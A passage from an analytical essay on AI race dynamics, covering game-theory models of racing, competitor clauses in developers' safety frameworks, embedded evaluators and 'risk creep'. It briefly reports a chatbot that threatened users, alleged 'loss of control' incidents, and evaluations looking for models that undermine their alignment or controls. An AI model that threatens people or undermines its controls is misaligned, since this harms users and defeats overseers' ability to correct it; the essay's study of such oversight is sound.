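A release may also lead rivals to launch a product sooner, cut planned testing short, or start a project they would otherwise have left for a year. The fourth premise is that these reactions, called the race effect, do not cancel the release's gains from displacement. Nobody has measured a race effect directly, but there is some theory about how racing makes developers less careful, a handful of episodes in which one release seems to have prompted another, and a record of companies copying each other's safety practices.

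### What a race effect costs

In the running example, with risks of 2% and 10%, the release breaks even at about 18% displacement. If it also adds *r* to the rival's chance, the condition becomes

*d* > *p*(1 − *q*) / [*q*(1 − *p*)] + *r* / *q*

The first term is the old threshold in a different form. The second is the race effect divided by the rival's original risk. If the race effect raises that risk from 10% to 12%, the second term is one fifth, so the break-even displacement rises by 20 percentage points.

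| Race effect | Displacement needed |
|---|---|
| Rival becomes 1 point safer | 8% |
| None | 18% |
| 2 points | 38% |
| 4 points | 58% |
| 8 points | 98% |

Small reactions from a rival are enough to add two percentage points to its risk. Suppose its 10% risk is the product of a 50% chance that it fields a comparable model in the next few years and a 20% chance that such a model causes a catastrophe. If the release raises these chances to 55% and 22%, the rival's risk rises to 12.1%. An outsider would struggle to detect either change.

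A release may also take customers from one rival while pushing several to move faster. If the risk from each of four rivals rises by half a percentage point, the total risk rises by almost two points.

The race effect matters most when the rival is already fairly careful. If a close competitor's model carries a 3% risk, a released model with a 2% risk has to displace about 66% of the competitor's risk to keep total risk from rising, even with no race effect. If the race effect adds one percentage point of risk, the released model has to displace 99%.

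### How racing erodes caution

The best-known formal treatment is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI avoids disaster, regardless of the precautions the losing teams took. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

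A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as just as bad as a disaster.

Take the simplest case, in which nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. With *n* teams, each has a 1 in *n* chance of winning. If one team shaves a little off its safety, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *s* is the safety level all the teams have chosen. But if it would have won anyway, it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing. The teams keep cutting until the gain and the loss balance, which happens at

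*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With µ = 2 and five fully hostile teams, each settles at a safety level of 0.4. The chance of disaster is then 60%, although no team could do better by changing its own choice.

In this model, a rival close behind makes the leader less careful. If every team knows everyone's capability, the only gap that matters is the one between the top two. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and hostility is 0.5, meaning that a team values a rival's success half as much as its own. The leader can then keep a safety level of 0.6, which gives its AI a 60% chance of working, without being overtaken. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, for a 30% chance of a success worth 1. Accepting defeat gives the runner-up a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options come to 0.3, so it has no reason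 to cut. If the gap shrinks to 0.1, the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster doubles from 40% to 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also analyzed an intermediate case, in which each team knows only its own capability. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2, meaning the spread in teams' capabilities is twice what a team could gain by abandoning safety altogether.

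| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra teams usually add to the danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than corner-cutting (µ = 5). With hostility of 0.5, the chance of disaster is then about 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

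Lower hostility always makes the race safer. The race is always safest when teams are completely ignorant, but knowing less isn't always safer. For example, with two teams, µ = 1 and hostility of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if everything is public.

Releasing a product isn't a move in this model, so the model provides no estimate of a release's effect on the race. A release can change the model's inputs, though, because it may draw another company into the race, worsen relations between those already in it, or show everyone how capable the developer is.

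The model also describes one race with one winner. AI companies release something every few months and several of them stay in business, so losing a round does a company less harm than losing the race does in the model, and the pressure to neglect safety in any one round should be weaker. No team in the model takes precautions out of conviction, and the careful developer would say that its conviction is what makes it different. A critic would answer that a company under commercial pressure may behave like the others whatever its convictions.

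### When catching up makes things safer

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a closer race is always more dangerous if everyone's capability is known. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) qualifies that with a later model, in which two states can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they have learned to make it safer. A disaster would hurt both.

If the two states are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, so catching up is dangerous, as in the earlier model. But if they are very hostile and the laggard is not far behind, it will cut corners in a gamble to overtake its rival. Catching up then lowers the shared risk, because the laggard no longer needs to gamble.

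So a careful developer that pulls ahead could discourage one rival and provoke another, depending on how far behind each is and how much it fears the leader winning. Amodei estimates that Chinese developers are six to 12 months behind. Whether that is far enough for them to give up on leading or close enough to tempt them into recklessness depends on their government as much as on their AI models. The theoretical model also deals with states, and a company that loses a product race has less to fear than a country that expects to lose a war.

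They also find that when neither side is yet using the riskiest version of a technology, research that makes that version safer can raise the total risk, because the competitors then start using it. A developer that shares its safety methods in the hope of doing good could therefore increase the risk. Past a certain point, however, further safety improvements reduce the risk.

The effect of what rivals know about each other is also less simple than in the 2013 model. As Trager (2024) explains in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, a competitor that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. When the truth is revealed, competitors that are far apart ease off, but those that are close cut safety drastically. On balance, public knowledge is less risky than private knowledge, except where a small lead almost decides the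 race.

A release could calm rivals who had imagined something worse, but a developer can also correct their beliefs by publishing test results, without selling the model. Restricting sales also doesn't prevent alarm if rivals already know about the model. They knew about Anthropic's Mythos-class models for weeks before the company put them on general sale, so the restriction can't have prevented any alarm the news caused.

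### Releases that followed releases

The clearest historical case is ChatGPT. Google had built a similar chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 but had let the public try only limited demonstrations. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's management treated it as an emergency. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in March.

Microsoft unveiled a chat version of its search engine, built on OpenAI's technology, the day after Google's announcement. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying "A race starts today". OpenAI's release had led Google to stop holding back, and Microsoft had hurried out a chatbot that users soon found would threaten to harm them.

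Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it recruited forecasters to estimate how the launch might speed up the rest of the field. They predicted that waiting another six months, or launching more quietly, would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months. This is still one of the few times a developer has tried to estimate, before a release, how much it would speed up rivals.

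Rivals have continued to react to each other's releases. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model called R1, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini days later, although it had announced that model before R1 appeared. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 impressed reviewers, it was Altman who declared an emergency this time. He told staff to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within a fortnight.

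It is harder to show that rivals also became less careful. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days to assess models, compared with months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient. That may be partly true, since software can now run many tests people used to do by hand, but it doesn't explain why outside testers should need less time.

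Ayobami's example from the same spring is Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although the company had committed to reporting its models' capabilities and limitations. The missing card doesn't prove that Google skipped the tests.

OpenAI has since faced more serious allegations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The company has yet to answer this in court. Even if Bonta is right about the haste, investors and customers can hurry a company as much as a rival's latest model can. There is good evidence that releases affect the timing of other releases, but the evidence that they reduce care is thinner, and nobody has separated the effect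 of a single release from the general pressure.

### A race that goes on regardless

The obvious defence of such a release is that rivals were going to race anyway. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz reads Amodei's January 2026 essay as arguing that others will go ahead whatever Anthropic does, so there is little point in trying to stop. Mowshowitz disagrees with the conclusion, but some later events that year support the premise. Rivals kept releasing models while OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have matched Anthropic's six-week delay that week. If rivals don't slow down when a developer holds back, its releases probably don't speed them up much either.

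This inference is reasonable but is based on short pauses. Companies plan models many months ahead, so a rival could not have changed course much within a few weeks even if it had wanted to. Several developers can also each truthfully say that their own next release will barely affect the pace, even though the releases together set it.

A release probably makes rivals race more when it surprises them. ChatGPT revealed a market that Google had not been hurrying to serve, and Google reacted strongly. Rivals learn very little from a model that roughly matches three others already on sale. The assumption that a release won't make rivals race is therefore safest for a developer that is slightly behind, but that developer's model is also less likely to draw customers away from anyone. A developer at the frontier, where Amodei wants Anthropic to be, has more influence and more customers to gain,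 but its releases are also the most likely to provoke a race.

The more ambitious defence is that a careful developer makes its rivals safer, so the race effect is negative. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first in September 2023. They add that these frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The laws are stronger evidence than the company policies, because a company can drop its own policy when it becomes inconvenient. If a release made the rival one point safer in this way, the displacement needed in the running example would fall from 18% to 8%.

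But Anthropic spread this practice by publishing a document, not by releasing a model, and it did so when OpenAI had the strongest model and far more users. Having products probably helped, since others might have paid less attention to a company with none. That is a reason to have models on sale, but Anthropic would still have had some on sale if it had held one back.

A developer that claims credit for setting rivals a good example has to accept that they may copy its bad examples too. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use this as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding the risk reports and public safety goals that Anthropic introduced in exchange. Other leading developers had also weakened commitments to pause by the summer, though it isn't clear that any of them was following Anthropic.

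### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

If rivals react to each other, they might also be able to agree to slow down together. The usual model for this is the prisoner's dilemma. Each cell of the table gives illustrative values for how good the outcome is, first for the careful developer and then for the rival.

| | Rival holds back | Rival presses on |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
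| Careful developer presses on | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The careful developer does better by pressing on, whatever the rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival presses on. The rival is in the same position, so both press on and get 1 each. Both would prefer the 3 they would get from holding back together, but for that they need a promise that each can trust.

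Karnofsky argues that the industry isn't in a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind would see a pause as an opportunity. That is probably true of those companies, but it would also be true in a prisoner's dilemma. A rival in the table gets its best result, 4, when the careful developer pauses alone. Whether the industry is in a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether the rival would prefer a joint pause to a joint race.

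Some rivals might prefer a joint race to a joint pause. A company a few months behind would still be behind when both developers resumed work, and it may not believe that the danger is real. Suppose it values a joint pause at 1 and a joint race at 2. The careful developer then can't persuade it to pause by offering to pause too, and Karnofsky's objection is a strong one. He didn't name the companies he had in mind, though, and he allowed that the situation could change.

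A rival like that might still accept a deal that gave it something besides the leader's restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the side that is behind gives up a particular kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In some conditions neither side gains by breaking the pact, so nobody has to enforce it. The title refers to the help that countries without nuclear weapons get with civilian nuclear power. A leading AI company would find such a deal hard to accept, since the discoveries worth sharing are usually the ones it sells.

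In both versions of the game, a developer gains nothing by pausing alone without asking for anything in return, but the best alternative differs. If enough rivals would prefer a joint pause, a developer should offer to pause on condition that they do too. If they wouldn't, the offer will fail, but the developer loses little beyond the time spent making it, since it has promised nothing unless they accept.

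### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic makes a version of that offer in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which lists three situations in which the company's conduct will depend on its competitors'. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have contributed to a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

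| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that strong argument | To reduce risk at least as much as they do, and to delay until it can |
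| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic has promised to hold back when it is clearly ahead, and to keep up with its rivals when they are all careful. It has made no such promise for the case the comparative argument is about, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it would be free to go ahead.

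The standard of proof also favours going ahead. Both promises to delay depend on clear or strong evidence about other companies, and Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether they apply. When Anthropic is uncertain about a rival, the promises therefore don't bind it. Under the opposite rule, Anthropic would hold back unless it had strong evidence that a careless rival was close. That rule would burden the company more, and Karnofsky would presumably object to it for the same reasons he objected to the old policy.

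Anthropic does not appear to have invoked either promise to delay. It attributed its six-week training delay to its own alignment and security standards and didn't cite the appendix. It may be close to the bar for a highly capable model, since METR estimates that its pace has roughly doubled in a year. METR's estimate doesn't quite match the company's test, which compares progress with what it would have been without AI's help.

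The third promise, to match a better safeguard, seems the most likely to affect what Anthropic does in an ordinary month. Williams and Freund praise it for supporting a race to the top and want other companies to copy it. It is also the only one of the three that can apply before models become highly capable.

In September, Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators regardless of what rivals did. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both since acted on their pledges.

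Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions of things like customer data and details of how some models are built.

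OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with narrower terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that its models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to check OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will study misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal workings, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers.

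*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement is not what Altman promised. Each group gets the resources OpenAI thinks its task requires, not an employee's general access. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. The company presents the scheme as fulfilling the White House Accord, which it signed after Altman's pledge, and Mowshowitz fears that it is quietly retreating to that weaker commitment. The scheme may still be a first step, since OpenAI calls it a first phase.

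One developer's example changed another's behaviour within about two months, but the second developer adopted a weaker version of the practice, which slows development only slightly. No rival has yet matched a promise that would delay its own next model.

The evaluators could still make such promises easier to keep. Anthropic's appendix requires strong evidence about competitors' safety, which a company can't gather from outside its rivals. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. It has to protect each company's secrets, but each could learn from METR's published conclusions whether the other's precautions are real. That might be enough for a deal between those two, but it would not meet the appendix's condition, which covers every competitor that has a highly capable model or soon will, including any that never lets an evaluator in.

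Governments could impose limits on companies that won't accept them voluntarily. Williams and Freund argued in March that if the trouble is a collective action problem, then by its own reasoning Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it had been. Amodei has since proposed a compulsory wait between finishing a model and using it to build the next. The wait would slow careless American rivals as well as careful ones, which no promise by Anthropic can do. It wouldn't apply to DeepSeek unless the Chinese government agreed to something similar.

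## How comparison with rivals changes what counts as acceptable risk

A careless rival can lead a careful developer to relax its rules and hurry its releases. Since 2023 several developers have added clauses to their safety frameworks for cases where a competitor accepts more risk than they do. A developer that relies on such a clause can release a model it would once have held back, even though the model is no safer.

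### One model, four baselines

Developers often estimate marginal risk because absolute risk is hard to measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so, as Williams and colleagues point out, there is little evidence for estimating the total chance of one. It is easier to tell whether a new model gives attackers more help than they already had, but the answer depends on what help the developer counts as already available.

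Suppose a developer will release a model only if it raises the yearly chance of a mass poisoning by no more than 0.5 in 1,000. With the new model on sale, the chance would be 3 in 1,000. The developer could measure the increase against a world without AI, the models of an earlier year, its own previous model, or a rival's model that anyone can already buy.

| Baseline | Yearly chance at the baseline | Added by the new model | Result |
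|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | Fails |
| Models of 2023 | 1.2 in 1,000 | 1.8 in 1,000 | Fails |
| The developer's last model | 2.3 in 1,000 | 0.7 in 1,000 | Fails |
| A rival's current model | 2.7 in 1,000 | 0.3 in 1,000 | Passes |

These numbers are invented. The new model is equally dangerous in every row, but it passes only if the developer chooses the rival's model as the baseline. The developer could also pass the test against its own last model by first releasing an intermediate model that raised the chance from 2.3 to 2.65 in 1,000. The intermediate model and the new one would then each add 0.35 in 1,000, and both would pass.

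A fixed baseline, such as the models of 2023, keeps the standard for acceptable risk from drifting as rivals release more dangerous models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, accepts that fixed baselines are clear and consistent but sees two drawbacks. A developer that uses one could fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards, and dangers change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment gets cheaper, for example, a poisoning becomes more likely even if nobody releases a new model. Under its older policies, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to measure a model's danger before safeguards, but reserved the right to reconsider the safeguards if a competitor's were weaker.

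A developer can also apply a different test, using a rival's model as a yardstick for how much risk is acceptable in its own. Suppose the rival's model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and the developer's has a 4% chance. The developer's model passes this test because it is safer. But if the two fail independently, releasing it raises the total risk from 5% to 8.8%, so its marginal risk is 3.8 percentage points. The results of the two tests differ most for misalignment, because a new model with bad aims mostly adds to the danger from existing ones. A developer that says its model compares well with a rival's may therefore have passed only the easier yardstick test, without showing that the model's marginal risk is low.

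### A rule from European transport

Regulators in other industries also compare new systems with old ones. European transport regulation includes a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". Williams and colleagues explain that it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If the best signalling system in use allows one fatal accident in every 100 million journeys, a new one must be at least as safe overall.

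Under the transport rule, a safer system raises the standard for every later one, whereas the AI clauses allow developers to lower their protections when a competitor's are weak. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

A new signalling system also usually replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model usually joins its rivals on the market. And a railway has to satisfy a regulator, while AI developers mostly judge for themselves whether their clauses apply.

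Williams and colleagues found a closer parallel in research on dangerous viruses. If several laboratories already work with a virus, the added risk from one more laboratory may seem fairly low, while work on a new virus is harder to justify. But biosecurity research is strictly regulated, unlike AI development.

### Anthropic's clause from 2023 to 2026

METR's 2023 proposal let a developer continue in unsafe conditions only as a last resort, and only if it admitted that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy, published that September, included its own exception, which the company has since rewritten twice.

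| Version | What a rival had to do | What Anthropic could then do | What it had to do in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Act so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would help to stop it | Loosen its own restrictions | Consult government authorities |
| October 2024 | Pass a capability threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so pose a serious risk to the world | Lower its safeguards, but keep them stronger than the rival's | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
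| February 2026 | Nothing | Go ahead even if the industry's total risk is high | Explain the comparison with rivals in public, and get extra approval if it matters a lot |

In 2023 Anthropic justified the exception to its safety policy as defence, since it might need a more powerful model to stop a clearly bad actor. In 2024 it argued instead that a rival would already have created the danger, so Anthropic's own contribution would be small. The newer reason covers far more situations, because the rival doesn't have to be malicious and Anthropic's model doesn't have to help against it. The 2024 version also required Anthropic only to lobby the government, rather than consult it before acting.

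The 2026 rewrite removed the rule, so an exception was no longer needed. Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund read this as implying that the company would pause if its safeguards fell short, and it has now dropped that commitment. They add that the commitment was always conditional in principle because of the 2024 clause, which Anthropic had put in a footnote.

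Under its old policy, Anthropic planned on strong safeguards but could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. It now plans on more modest safeguards and will adopt the stronger ones only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. For example, the old policy implied that Anthropic would protect model weights from state-backed attackers, but it now only recommends this to the whole industry.

Anthropic also dropped its requirement to explain how it had dealt with misalignment risks. Claude Opus 4.6 would have triggered that requirement by crossing the old threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic now recommends that AI companies make a strong argument that they have dealt with these risks, at a higher threshold, though it doesn't promise to make one itself. But it has not lowered any safeguard already in place.

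Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic can now be the first to cross a threshold, whereas the 2024 footnote required that another developer had already crossed it or was about to. A company that goes first can't say that its contribution to the risk is small, because no rival's model already poses a similar risk. Anthropic's separate promise to delay if it has a clear lead partly addresses this, but it applies only to its most capable models.

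Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with a requirement to explain itself if it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but decides to go ahead partly because other developers' models would pose much of that risk anyway. It must then publish what it knows about its competitors' capabilities and safeguards, and how that affected its judgement. It must also describe any benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

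If comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can't approve the risk report alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to choose some of its directors, must also approve it. A version of the policy from late April lets the trust request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers, so it doesn't have to rely on the company's own account.

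These conditions would make careless use of the comparative argument embarrassing. But Anthropic itself decides whether the industry's risk is high and how much the comparison mattered. If it rates the risk as low, as it has so far, none of the extra duties apply. Anthropic lists two updates to the policy since early April and mentions no change to these rules in its summaries.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

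Fortune (2025) reported that, under a clause added in April 2025, OpenAI would consider releasing a model it judged to be a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk".

The section on marginal risk in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its safeguards in response to a rival's model only under certain conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has a model with the dangerous capability and no comparable safeguards. It must judge that lowering its own safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

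OpenAI's conditions therefore cover both the marginal test and the yardstick test. They are hard to satisfy if the company takes them literally, since it may be impossible to rigorously confirm the state of a rival's safeguards from outside. The clause also covers systems that a rival has developed but not released, which are the hardest to check. But it does not define a meaningful increase, and nobody outside the company has to agree that the conditions hold.

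Google DeepMind's original framework, from 2024, didn't mention competitors. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It deleted that sentence in September 2025, but could still relax security for a model whose capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. It argues that some precautions do little for society unless every developer takes them.

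Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that neither of two equally dangerous models would reach the threshold, because the scenario could occur with either. If another company had already released a model that could help make a plague, Meta could release one too without crossing its critical threshold. Williams and colleagues say it's unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice, so the company may not read it this literally.

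Microsoft and Amazon also ask what a model adds to existing tools or research. At least six of the 13 organisations that had published frameworks by October 2025 referred to marginal risk relative to competitors, some only by implication.

### Whether any developer has invoked a clause

No developer appears to have publicly invoked one of these clauses. Anthropic said in April that the situation the clauses were meant for hadn't arisen, and given its later risk ratings, it didn't need to rely on a comparison with rivals.

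OpenAI had a more obvious opportunity to cite a rival with GPT-6 Astra, the first case that its 2025 clause might have covered, but it tightened its safeguards instead. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first at the critical level for cybersecurity and would need stronger safeguards. OpenAI could have argued that Anthropic's Mythos models were already on sale, but it presented the release as one that met a higher standard. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, it also said that it was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards.

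The clause may not last. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds mostly written in 2023. It doesn't appear to have published the new version yet. But OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep some form of the clause. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, and a rival without such monitoring can serve more customers with the same chips.

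The lack of public announcements is better evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic have not relied on comparisons with rivals than it is for the other companies. OpenAI would have had to announce that it was lowering its safeguards, and Anthropic would have had to explain its decision. Meta would have nothing to announce, because it compares a model with existing ones when deciding whether the model is dangerous at all.

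### How standards can fall

Williams and colleagues warn that when developers measure risk against their competitors, the least responsible developer sets the baseline for the industry. They think that if this developer drops a safeguard, the others may quickly do the same to avoid a disadvantage, unless a government steps in.

Standards can also fall gradually, a process the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Each developer adds a small amount of risk that seems reasonable compared with what is already on the market, and the next developer starts from the new level. Because each step looks acceptable, there may never be a point at which anyone objects. Chris Painter of METR raised a similar concern about Anthropic's rewrite, telling TIME that without a fixed threshold to trigger a warning, danger could slowly increase unnoticed.

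Suppose every model on the market has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each developer takes as much risk as its rule allows. The table shows the highest risk a new model could carry under each of four rules. In the last column, a reckless rival has just released a model with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

| Rule for a new model | First release | Tenth release | After a rival reaches 5% |
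|---|---|---|---|
| No riskier than 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| No riskier than the safest model on the market | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Safer than the riskiest model on the market | Just under 1% | Just under 1% | Just under 5% |
| Up to 10% riskier than the riskiest model on the market | 1.1% | 2.6% | 5.5% |

If each release may be 10% riskier than the riskiest model on the market, the permitted risk compounds. Starting from 1%, it rises to 1.1% for the first release, 1.21% for the second and about 2.6% for the tenth. By the seventeenth it passes 5%, the level that the reckless rival reached in one step. Four companies that each release four models a year would make seventeen releases in little more than a year.

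A rule that a model must be safer than the riskiest one on the market stops this upward creep, since nobody may exceed the existing maximum. But it doesn't protect against a single reckless developer. Once a rival's risk reaches 5%, a developer that has kept its models at 1% could release one almost five times as dangerous and still truthfully claim to be safer than its rival. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival has this weakness on its own, so its other condition, that total risk must not rise meaningfully, matters a great deal.

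The standard in the second row is close to the transport rule, and a reckless rival doesn't affect it. It would also become stricter over time. If someone released a model with a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, every later model would have to be at least as safe.

A lower standard may be hard to reverse. The permitted risk falls back to about 1% if the reckless rival withdraws its model, but a rival that has published the weights can't withdraw them. Its model could then remain the riskiest one available for as long as people keep copies, so a developer that compares itself with open models may always have an excuse to use the lower standard.

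The example is exaggerated in one respect; a careful developer may stay well below the risk limit a rule sets because it cares about safety or its reputation. OpenAI did not use its clause for Astra. No developer has adopted a 10% rule either. Developers use words such as "small" and "meaningfully", which could mean less than 10% or much more.

### The case against a fixed limit

Karnofsky thinks one developer can do little by keeping to a fixed limit alone, even though a fixed limit looks best in that table. Suppose three rivals each sell a model with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and all the models fail independently. The rivals' models together create a 14.3% risk. If a careful developer adds a model with a 5% chance, the total rises to 18.5%, but if it keeps to its 1% limit, the total rises only to 15.1%. The limit removes 3.4 percentage points and leaves more than four fifths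 of the risk.

Karnofsky's point is even stronger for misuse, where the harms overlap and a stricter fourth developer may prevent almost nothing. But for independent failures such as misalignment, 3.4 percentage points is a lot of extra risk to accept for the sake of matching rivals, more than three times what the careful developer would otherwise add. Limiting the risk of each model also doesn't limit the total. Ten independent models with a 1% risk each have a combined risk of 9.6%, compared with 16.2% if the first has a 1.1% risk and each later model is 10% riskier than the one before.

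Karnofsky also objected that a fixed limit discourages honesty. He had felt pressure to find that models were below the thresholds, and he expected franker reports once an unwelcome finding no longer forced the company to stop or slow down.

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk six months after the rewrite, which is some evidence for this. But METR's criticism of the same report suggests that removing the penalty was not enough to make it accurate.

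A rival clause also gives developers a reason to distort their claims about risk. Under a fixed limit, a company that wants to release a model has to show that the model is not very dangerous, whereas a rival clause lets it argue instead that its competitors are dangerous and that its own model adds little risk. Williams and Freund similarly think that if Anthropic had kept its pause commitment and invoked the footnote, it would have been tempted to call its marginal risk small even if it wasn't.

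Karnofsky had considered waiting until Anthropic needed the footnote, and did not think this would obviously have been wrong. But he feared that if the company invoked it and the public did not care, other developers would conclude that they could drop safety promises as soon as they became inconvenient. He preferred to change the policy openly in advance and replace the old promises with ambitious but achievable goals. He compares this to a runner who goes faster by aiming for a personal record than for a world record. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish such goals in a safety roadmap and grade itself on them.

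### Two verdicts on the rewrite

Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite, which dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause, but came to see it more favourably. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger, and that a report admitting a high risk while defending the release won't cause the same alarm. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they would rather it were honest about that than leave in place a promise it wouldn't follow.

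They give Anthropic credit for the roadmap and for the new risk reports, which cover some internal models and explain why it is going ahead. Their main reservation is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest modest promises it could have made whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval for releasing models above a set capability level. Neither would have required a pause, so the comparison with rivals doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't make them.

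Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic was right to admit the change before it needed to break a promise, but he is much less forgiving about the promise itself. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to its commitments. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and supports the rewrite, concedes that much of the early text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were. He calls this poor judgement, including on his own part. The promise probably earned Anthropic some goodwill because people outside the company relied on it, and Anthropic kept that goodwill for more than two years before withdrawing the promise.

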